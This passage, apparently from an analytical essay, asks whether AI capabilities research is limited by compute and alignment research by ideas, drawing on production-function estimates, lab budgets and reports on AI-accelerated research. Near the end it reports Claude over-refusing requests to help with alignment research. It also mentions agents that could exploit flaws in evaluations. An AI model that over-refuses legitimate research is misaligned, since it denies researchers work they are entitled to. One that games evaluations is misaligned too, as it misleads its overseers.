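The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. The Epoch AI essay predicts strong compute bottlenecks but puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15 percent.

### The limits on compute alone

The production function treats thinking and compute alike, so if it limits the gains from adding only one, it also limits the gains from adding only the other. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, making either input unlimited while holding the other fixed raises the pace of research to at most 5.7 times today's.

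Critics doubt that compute and labour are strong complements, because compute has already grown so much. By one critic's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Even with the higher labour figure, compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold. If compute and labour matter equally today and ρ is −0.4, compute must have mattered about 40 times as much as labour in 2012 (10,000^0.4 ≈ 40). Doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up progress by only about 1.5 percent, which is hard to believe of a young field with so much left to try. Strong complements would also mean that labs spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share hasn't shrunk.

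Davidson found this argument persuasive against a bottleneck in raw compute, but less so against one in near-frontier experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less since 2012, and may have fallen. If they are the bottleneck, labs would also have to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number, which is consistent with how their spending has grown. The history and Whitfill and Wu's regressions therefore count against strong complementarity between thinking and raw compute, but neither rules out a bottleneck in large experiments.

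The same critic imagined a lab that has OpenAI's chips, but where nobody is better than OpenAI's median technical employee and everybody thinks ten times more slowly. That lab would presumably fall far behind. If worse thinking would set a lab back that far, it would be a strange coincidence if better thinking stopped helping at exactly the level labs have reached today.

### How ideas accumulate

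Another problem with using the production function alone is that it covers a single period. It relates this month's progress to this month's compute and thinking, but leaves out how last month's ideas changed what the compute can do. If a lab with enough compute for 100 experiments a month finds an algorithm that halves the compute each one needs, it can run 200 a month from then on. Thinking that adds little progress in the month it happens can therefore add a lot over the following years.

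Whitfill and Wu do place their production function inside an equation for growth over time:

growth of A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, F is the production function and L is cognitive labour. φ sets whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as old ones accumulate, λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, and θ is a scaling factor. In this equation, better algorithms make AI labour more plentiful but don't reduce the compute that experiments need. Critics would replace K with A × K, so that better algorithms do both. Progress can then keep accelerating even when compute and labour are complements, because both grow. The change would also lower the raw-compute estimate of the elasticity, since compute would have become cheaper than rental prices show.

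Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment and for a full training run by the same proportion, so labs that keep enlarging their models can run no more of these experiments than before. A lab could run more by keeping its models at a fixed level of ability for a while and using each efficiency gain for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the whole loop would sustain itself, without settling what the production function looks like. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or compute if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is increasing. In a note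 published by METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation where they work, two of the co-authors describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, including one in experiments.

### Measuring it directly

The most direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials in 2025, and researchers associated with Epoch AI proposed randomising researchers' compute budgets. They also suggested testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace large ones. But few organisations could run a full-scale test, because it requires the compute for a full-scale training run. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised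 experiment among the data they wanted labs to produce.

To make the experiment cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could help show which input is scarcer but would be little use for estimating the elasticity, because doubling the researchers gives nearly the same gain whether ρ is −0.4 or 0. Asking about ten times the researchers would be better because, with equal weights on researchers and compute, the gain would be 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2-fold if it is 0.

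Even when AI agents make thinking cheap, experiments can remain expensive. METR (2026) ran six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and gave them constant access to four groups of H100 chips. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400, for each 1 percent improvement. The best agents found real improvements, but beyond a budget of about $3,000, none matched what people could achieve with the same money, even after more than $10,000 of spending.

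The large share for experiments may not be evidence of a compute bottleneck, because METR thinks its agents probably ran experiments inefficiently. They may have used compute in place of thinking. METR also had no runs in which people and agents worked together, which would be closer to human-steered text generation.

### What the estimates imply for a brainstorming tool

These elasticities all treat research labour as a whole, but having ideas is only part of it. Suppose finding ideas takes up a fifth of a researcher's working time and a brainstorming tool halves that fifth. Each researcher then gets about 11 percent more done, which is roughly equivalent to a 10 percent increase in staff. The table shows how much faster progress would be under each estimate, assuming that the two inputs have equal weights and that compute (near-frontier experiments in the last row) stays fixed.

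| Estimate | Elasticity | 10 percent more thinking | Twice the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 5.0 percent | 47 percent |
| Davidson's range | 0.83 to 1 | 4.9 percent | 40 to 41 percent |
| Manufacturing, cited by Epoch AI | 0.71 | 4.8 percent | 38 percent |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a tool this modest, the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson changes the estimated gain by about a tenth of a percentage point. Even an elasticity of 0.1 would leave a gain of nearly 4 percent. Thinking becomes useless only if the elasticity is almost exactly zero, and the estimate of zero comes from the regression that assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

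Even if that estimate is right, it supports the alignment argument only to the extent that the tool adds more thinking of the same kind. Whitfill and Wu assume that x, the benefit of extrapolating from small runs, is fixed. An idea that let researchers learn as much from runs half the size would double x, and therefore double the number of near-frontier experiments. With an elasticity of zero and experiments as the scarce input, that could double the pace of progress.

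We can't tell from these elasticities whether capabilities research is compute-limited, because that depends on the weight of compute. With ρ at −0.4, 10 percent more thinking produces a gain of 7.9 percent if the weight is 0.2, but only 1.9 percent if it is 0.8. Switching from the manufacturing elasticity to Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate changes the gain only from 4.8 to 5.0 percent.

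## What do AI labs' budgets, staff and past advances show?

The elasticities leave the weight of compute open, but a lab's budget gives a rough way to estimate it. Suppose a lab can buy as much compute and hire as many people as it likes at fixed prices. If an extra dollar of compute would help more than an extra dollar of wages, the lab should move money into compute until the two help equally. At that point

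gain from 1 percent more compute / gain from 1 percent more labour = spending on compute / spending on labour

If a lab has found its best mix of compute and staff, and spends three times as much on compute as on staff, its weight on compute must be about 0.75.

### Chips and salaries

Epoch AI has collected figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from their stock market filings, and for Anthropic from press reports.

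| Company and period | Research and development compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59 percent |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75 percent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72 percent |

Anthropic's staff figure includes its other costs, and all three staff figures include people who do no research, so compute's share of research spending is probably higher than the table shows. Taken at face value, the table indicates that capabilities research is compute-limited. With a weight of 0.75 on compute and the elasticity from American manufacturing, 10 percent more thinking would speed up progress by only 2.4 percent.

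But labs can't hire as many good researchers as they like at a fixed wage. If a lab can't find enough of them, labour's share of the budget understates its importance. The compute column also includes final training runs and the production of training data, which aren't experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses different weights, from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

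software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With these exponents, 10 percent more labour speeds up progress by 5.4 percent, more than twice the gain under the budget weights, and 10 percent more compute speeds it up by 4.4 percent. If the exponents are right, labour limits capabilities research slightly more than compute does. Whether to call this research compute-limited therefore depends on which set of weights one accepts, and neither set comes from an experiment.

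AI labs' spending on compute suggests that they want more of it. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Cash doesn't seem to be holding it back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, and expects it to need more. Much of this compute serves customers, so the totals are weak evidence about research. But OpenAI's spending on research and development compute alone also grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

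### What the research compute is for

Most of that money doesn't go into the models that people use. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million in total.

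The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch allowed for a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Combining all the low values gives a cost of $130 million, and combining all the high values gives $1.2 billion, which is still only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise when MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. MiniMax's figure depends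 heavily on one video model, Hailuo, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to about 12 percent.

These figures are consistent with capabilities researchers having to wait for chips. OpenAI spends several times as much on experiments as on training its finished models, and a lab with twice the chips could run more experiments.

But the same figures also show how much a lab spends because it doesn't know what will work. If OpenAI's researchers had known in advance which experiments would succeed, they could have skipped most of the others. If better choices had saved a fifth of the $4.5 billion that didn't go into final runs, for example, OpenAI would have had $900 million more to spend, nearly twice what it paid for the final runs. The true saving would be smaller, because not all of the $4.5 billion paid for experiments, but it would still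 be large.

Denain and Wu suggest a test. A company behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders' papers, rumours or the leaders' own models, so it should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The test is inconclusive so far because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide. It is still the right test to run, because comparing labs that must find out what works with labs that can partly copy it shows how much experimentation that knowledge saves.

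### Algorithms, data and scale

If ideas matter so much to capabilities research, past progress should show it. Researchers usually measure this by how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that it fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models from different years, estimates about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

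Over two years, progress of threefold a year cuts the compute needed to a ninth, while 60-fold a year cuts it to one part in 3,600. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate is about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, while MIRI's also counts later training. MIRI's also follows whichever model reached an existing level with the least compute, which may owe part of its efficiency to what its developer learned from the leaders.

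If training compute doubles each year, that growth and the sixfold gain from algorithms are together equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute. Algorithms account for 72 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale, or 56 percent if training compute grows fourfold each year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that the figure was often far lower, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. At the prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, 10²⁶ operations cost between $120 million and $560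 million. Even the higher figure is under 6 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different uses of compute. The research before a final training run usually uses much more compute than the run itself, and algorithmic progress comes from that research. For example, a lab might run 10,000 experiments, keep the 50 changes that worked and train a far better model on the same number of chips as before. All of its progress would be algorithmic, but most of it would have depended on the compute used for experiments.

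Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical published model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained different combinations of them. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments were small and the benchmarks easy, so the gains at frontier labs may have been different. Data can improve through ideas, such as a new way to filter web pages, and a good idea can help a lot. It can also improve through collecting more pages and running the filter over them, which mostly takes labour and compute. The 12-fold figure doesn't separate the two, so it can't be credited wholly to ideas or to resources.

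How much an idea helps also depends on scale. In the comparison described earlier, the advantage of transformers over older LSTM networks grew with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this can distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company also trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations, the old algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, a gain of only 2.5 times.

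The distortion may be modest from one year to the next, but it can be huge over a decade in which training runs grew enormously, because each old idea gets credit for all the compute that labs have bought since. Davidson guesses that the companies measure every few months, which would make their figures nearly right, but the companies haven't published the comparison that would show this. A lab may therefore need a lot of compute to find out whether a new idea from a brainstorming tool is any good.

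### What researchers say

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers said that small experiments were limited mainly by the time it took to write the code, and large ones by a shortage of compute. The researchers weren't sure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, since some algorithms help only at large scale.

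Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in November 2025 that there were more AI companies than ideas. That is almost the opposite of premise 1. His company has far less compute than the largest labs, so it has reason to hope that ideas matter more, but the remark is still some evidence against the view that capabilities researchers have plenty of ideas and lack only chips. People also quote his older remark that 95 percent of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments is much less useful. The two remarks are more compatible than they seem, because if only a few big experiments matter, a lab has to choose them well, and a mistake may cost millions of dollars.

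Others reply that good taste is fairly common among researchers, that most of the labour is engineering, and that labs compete about as hard for fast engineers as for research scientists. This fits Forethought's account of small experiments. The "labour" in Greenblatt's formula may therefore have been mostly engineering. If so, a tool that only helped people think would have given capabilities research much less than the 5.4 percent worked out above.

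Forecasts are weaker evidence. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and skilled general forecasters 8 percent, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the forecasters' median rose to 18 percent, but the experts' rose only to 20.5 percent. The experts may have already expected such AI, or they may have thought that something other than research skill would limit progress. Both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to start growing much faster.

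### The slow corporation

Nobody has run the decisive experiment, so people argue from imagined labs. One, described earlier, has OpenAI's chips but slower and less able staff. Those who expect AI to speed up research think this "slow corporation" would fall far behind, and they infer that a lab whose staff thought ten times faster would pull far ahead.

That doesn't follow. If thinking and compute are complements, cutting either one by some factor slows progress more than raising it by the same factor speeds progress up. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, a lab that thinks ten times more slowly progresses at 24 percent of its former pace, or about four times more slowly, while a lab that thinks ten times faster progresses only 2.4 times as fast. With a weight of 0.8 on compute, the slow lab keeps 52 percent of its pace and the fast lab gains just 38 percent. So the slow corporation could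 do badly even if today's labs have little to gain from faster thinking.

The formula's returns shrink gradually, with no hard ceiling at today's level of thinking. The defenders' point about coincidence is a good reason to doubt such a ceiling, but we can't use the thought experiment to work out how quickly returns shrink.

It also combines several changes that can occur separately in practice. A slow corporation writes code slowly, notices a failing run slowly and takes ten times as long to read a graph. Human-steered text generation would fix none of these problems, though it might supply some of the quality of thought that the slow corporation lacks. We can't infer how much quality of thought contributes from the intuition that all the changes together matter a great deal.

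### When code is cheap

Since then, engineering has come to take much less human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

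Overall progress has sped up much less than that. METR (2026), in a July note on Anthropic's researchers, guesses that research and development as a whole will go twice as fast once each researcher is about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a smaller gain, 15 to 20 percent, from engineers who work 1.6 times as fast. The gain shrinks at each step because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress.

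Faster coding can make a brainstorming tool more valuable to capabilities researchers, even though it also makes compute a bigger obstacle. A project might take two days of deciding what to do, five days of coding and three days of waiting for results. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project shrinks from ten days to six. Deciding then takes a third of the time, up from a fifth, and waiting takes half, up from three tenths. A brainstorming tool that halved the deciding time would make the original project 11 percent faster and the shorter one 20 percent faster.

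The example assumes that everything else has to wait for people to decide. In a lab with a long queue for chips, people can decide while they wait, so deciding faster gains them nothing. Such queues are more likely when code is easy to write, because researchers can write more experiments than the lab can run. They then need to choose better which experiments to run first.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It warns that research has many potential bottlenecks and probably won't speed up as much as these activities have. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute, and that its staff's remaining advantage is in choosing problems, deciding which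 results to trust and recognising dead ends.

However, Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that's right, a steady supply of original ideas matters less to capabilities research than people who prize originality think. Either way, researchers need judgement to decide what to scale up.

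Anthropic has tried to measure that judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude that could see how the session had ended then compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. The result shows that researchers at a lab with billions of dollars of compute sometimes waste effort that a well-timed suggestion could have saved. It doesn't show that models have better judgement in general, because Anthropic picked moments where people had chosen badly.

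The broadest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's team spent 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace, faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If compute alone had been holding Anthropic back, AI assistance shouldn't have sped up its progress this much.

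There are reasons to be cautious about the estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part that bears on premise 1.

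Tadepalli raises a more fundamental objection, which is that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation when the relevant compute is what researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible lab buys more chips so that they can test their additional ideas. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half. More experiments would then account for much of the apparent effect of AI labour, although the lab bought the extra chips because that labour had made them worth having.

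Compute and thinking are also becoming harder to separate as research inputs. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so thinking at these labs increasingly uses compute that could have gone to experiments. A person who samples ten paragraphs at a time from a language model uses almost no compute by comparison. This makes sampling a more attractive way for capabilities researchers to improve their judgement if they are limited by chips.

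Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weak form. Compute is a major limit on capabilities research, but not the only one. The labs' budgets suggest it's the largest, though Greenblatt's weights would put labour slightly ahead. Labs spend most of their research compute finding out what works, and the people who run them say that choosing what to try is the part they still can't hand over. A tool that helped them choose which ideas to test could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to a single company, but one that only gave them more ideas to test would do little for them.

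## Is alignment research really short of ideas?

According to premise 2, better ideas would speed up alignment research more than extra experiments or labour would. Alignment researchers disagree about this. Some think the field lacks basic theory, while others say they have more promising directions than researchers to follow them. Still others blame institutions, or the difficulty of turning a vague worry into an exact question.

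### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

The usual argument for premise 2 starts from the claim that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where a paradigm is, roughly, an approach that has solved important problems and that later researchers build on. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, has a paradigm. A new paper in the field usually proves a familiar type of result, such as a minimum number of steps a problem requires, and trained readers know how to judge it. An alignment paper often has to start by explaining what its author thinks the problem is.

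*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page about agent foundations (the attempt to say mathematically what an agent is), says that researchers in the field have no shared concepts or methods but agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems to explain. It says this is why they often work on finding definitions. Others deny that there is even an agreed description of the alignment problem.

One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* doubts that people who use the word "paradigm" share a precise meaning, and notes that most don't seem to have read Kuhn. If calling alignment research "pre-paradigmatic" means that it lacks concepts, then it needs new ideas. But Kuhn wrote that a paradigm wins because it is better than its rivals at solving problems that researchers already consider acute. On Kuhn's account, the label means that no approach to alignment has had a success impressive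 enough to win over people with other approaches. That could be true even if the field had dozens of approaches, so the label alone doesn't show that it is short of ideas.

### The case for a shortage of ideas

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a better argument by pointing to something missing. He says we don't know the "type signature" of human values. In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. A utility function, for example, takes a possible state of the world and returns a number. Wentworth thinks it's fairly clear that human values aren't utility functions and can't be read off from people's decisions or behaviour. People also care about the world itself, not only about what they perceive. A convincing but false report that a child is safe doesn't give a parent what they want.

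When someone asked why a reinforcement learning agent's reward function couldn't represent human values, Wentworth replied that even this requires specifying the inputs and outputs in advance. Nobody knows what they should be. A formal description that could represent values would let researchers start analysing how an AI system might learn them, even if it didn't specify anyone's actual values. No experiment would obviously produce such a description, and neither would hiring more engineers. If Wentworth is right that the problem is central, this part of alignment research is idea-limited in the strict sense.

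*You Are What You Eat* (2025) identifies another gap in theory. It argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that researchers don't understand well enough how data shapes what a model learns. One relevant theory describes an idealised learner that prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × L + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose one solution has an average error 0.001 lower than another's, but its λ is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, accuracy is worth 10 points and simplicity 92, so the learner chooses the simpler, less accurate solution. With a million examples, accuracy is worth 1,000 points and simplicity 138, and the choice reverses.

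The worry is that "do what people want" is a complex solution, and that many training datasets also allow a simpler, dangerous one. Trying more datasets may reveal particular failures, but a theory that identified the dangerous datasets in advance would be worth many experiments.

There is also an argument that more labour wouldn't help much. Researchers who can lead a new direction in alignment tend to start their own instead of speeding up someone else's. If every direction would succeed after 30 years, adding researchers wouldn't shorten the wait. If the time needed was equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 40 years, a single researcher would take 30 years on average and the fastest of four would take 24. Quadrupling the researchers would therefore save only six years, the same as a tool that made the single researcher 25 percent faster.

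These numbers are invented, but they show how a field can gain more from helping each person think than from hiring. This is the strongest argument for human-steered text generation, provided it does speed up thinking. The argument fits some kinds of alignment research much better than others. It fits interpretability less well, for instance, because that work is easier to divide among many people.

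### Does alignment need compute?

Wentworth also doubts that compute limits alignment research at all. In an April 2025 comment under Vladimir_Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Wentworth called that assumption "dubious at best". The one exception Wentworth could imagine involved inference compute, which is used to run a finished model. If AI systems do the thinking, a field that lacks only ideas can get more of them by using more inference compute.

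Lucas Teixeira had predicted in the same discussion that once AI could automate research, labs would keep most of their compute for their own projects, leaving outside researchers unable to compete. Wentworth replied that several companies have plenty of compute and that only one of them needs to sell access to its models.

Neither position is well supported by data, and they are partly about different kinds of research. Wentworth is thinking of theory, where a person with a good model may need little else. Even so, *The Plan*, a 2025 update on Wentworth's research with David Lorell, predicts that human understanding will remain the main bottleneck when AI does part of the work. Its reason is that people must be able to tell real progress from slop, which makes the shortage one of judgement as much as of ideas.

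### More directions than researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) that Anthropic's alignment team had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." They gave this as their reason for building AI agents that could take over well-specified problems, leaving researchers more time for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement.

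A queue of this kind makes extra ideas less valuable, though not worthless. Suppose a team has 30 directions, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten researchers who each work on one. The team always picks the best directions. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the total value of the team's work by about 61 percent. Doubling the number of directions would raise it by about 11 percent if the new ones were as good on average as the old, because the team could replace its weaker projects with better ones. This team is labour-limited, and premise 2 is false for it.

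An 11 percent gain would still be good for a tool that costs almost nothing, but it depends on the team knowing which directions are best. An exciting direction isn't necessarily a good one, and a team might have 30 exciting directions, none of which would solve the hardest part of the problem. Wentworth could therefore be right about the missing theory even if Wen and colleagues do have a queue of exciting directions.

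Evidence from safety organisations suggests that they are short of a particular kind of labour. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, based on February 2026 responses from 59 leaders and prominent thinkers, includes the statement that talent, not funding, is currently the field's binding constraint. But the field isn't short of applicants. Research fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

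In interviews, team leads, founders and hiring managers at technical organisations said they had too few senior people to supervise and train juniors, even when money was available. A senior researcher decides which problems a junior should work on and notices when a project is going nowhere. The apparent labour shortage is therefore partly a shortage of people who know what is worth doing. A brainstorming tool might give senior researchers better ideas, but it wouldn't give them more time to supervise, and it could leave them with less if they had to read everything their juniors generated with it.

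### Turning worries into questions

A third diagnosis falls between these two. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) distinguishes carrying out a specified experiment, exploring an open technical problem, turning a vague concern into a precise question, and choosing which questions matter. AI was already automating specified experiments when Africa wrote in March 2026. Africa thinks the difficulty of turning vague concerns into precise questions holds up most of the agendas of the team Africa works with, and reports that three of the five include an explicit statement that the right crisp questions haven't been found.

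For example, researchers talk about a language model's "persona", the character it seems to adopt. To make this precise, they might define it as a cluster of internal states, a hidden variable that affects many answers, or a pattern that the model's behaviour keeps returning to. Each definition leads to different experiments, and all of them could miss what made people worry about personas.

Africa describes a use of AI close to human-steered text generation, in which the AI suggests 20 possible formalisations and a person evaluates them. Africa expected this to bring an improvement of "something like 2x", but no step change within 18 months, because the model can't replace the person's judgement about which formalisation captures the concern. If a team spends 60 percent of its time on formalisation and does it twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives a 43 percent speedup for the whole project.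 If it spends 10 percent, the speedup is 5 percent.

This is some of the most direct support for the argument, but it is one researcher's estimate. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and asks readers to suggest benchmarks. Five agendas are also a small sample, and they come from a team that deliberately focuses on this kind of problem.

Under the definitions used so far, a precise question is an idea, so Africa's diagnosis partly supports premise 2. But if a model can easily produce 20 formalisations, the scarce thing is a good formalisation that somebody has recognised as good.

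Wen and colleagues come close to the same view. They expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations on which AI agents can improve their results without exploiting flaws. To design such an evaluation for deception, a researcher has to decide what counts as deception, which is Africa's problem in a more practical form. They are short of labour now, but they expect to need better questions as agents relieve that shortage. Premise 2 could therefore become truer as carrying out ideas takes less labour.

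### Institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines plans to automate alignment research. It argues that the main obstacles are structural, that smarter AI would not necessarily remove them, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. By contrast, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when more capable AI would make the research more productive just as the risks grow.

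Africa's post describes two problems in alignment research that better ideas wouldn't fix. An AI model can refuse to help with the research even when it is able to, and Africa reports that Claude over-refuses such requests. Africa also reports that Google DeepMind has trouble filling theory positions.

If institutions are the main limit everywhere, then premise 2 is false and a brainstorming tool would achieve little. But the paper's claim is about automating research on a large scale, which requires organisations to direct and check a great deal of work. One theorist working with a language model needs much less of this. Institutional limits are a stronger objection to the hope that a theorist's new idea would change what labs do, because a lab has to notice the idea, assign people to it and accept the trade-offs. In the discussion under Vladimir_Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic similarly said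 that AI agents are unlikely to pursue a line of research that the lab's leaders don't respect.

### What limits each kind of work

These diagnoses conflict less if we divide alignment research into kinds of work. Theory fits premise 2 best. It needs little compute beyond what its AI assistants use, and adding researchers may not produce a result sooner. In March 2026, Africa expected well-specified mathematical work to be automated perhaps 6 to 12 months later than experiments. At the time, the best model scored 37.5 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. Models have since nearly solved that tier. Now that proofs are easier to get, theorists are increasingly limited by not knowing what to prove.

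Interpretability is more mixed. Researchers must still decide what would count as an explanation of a neural network, but once they have a method, they can divide the work and apply it to many models. Some methods also take a lot of compute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) estimated that finding all of a model's features with sparse autoencoders would take far more compute than training the model. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large list. A longer list takes more compute, and finding every feature would require covering every layer of the model.

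That estimate probably still holds for anyone who wants a complete list of features from this method. It was always rough, since the researchers who made it didn't know how many features there were, or even whether "all the features" was the right goal. It also matters less now. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary overview of the field, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and Anthropic published work that month on tracing circuits, the chains of internal steps that produce particular outputs. The estimate shows that one ambitious project would be compute-limited, not that interpretability as a whole is, and a better method could make the complete list unnecessary.

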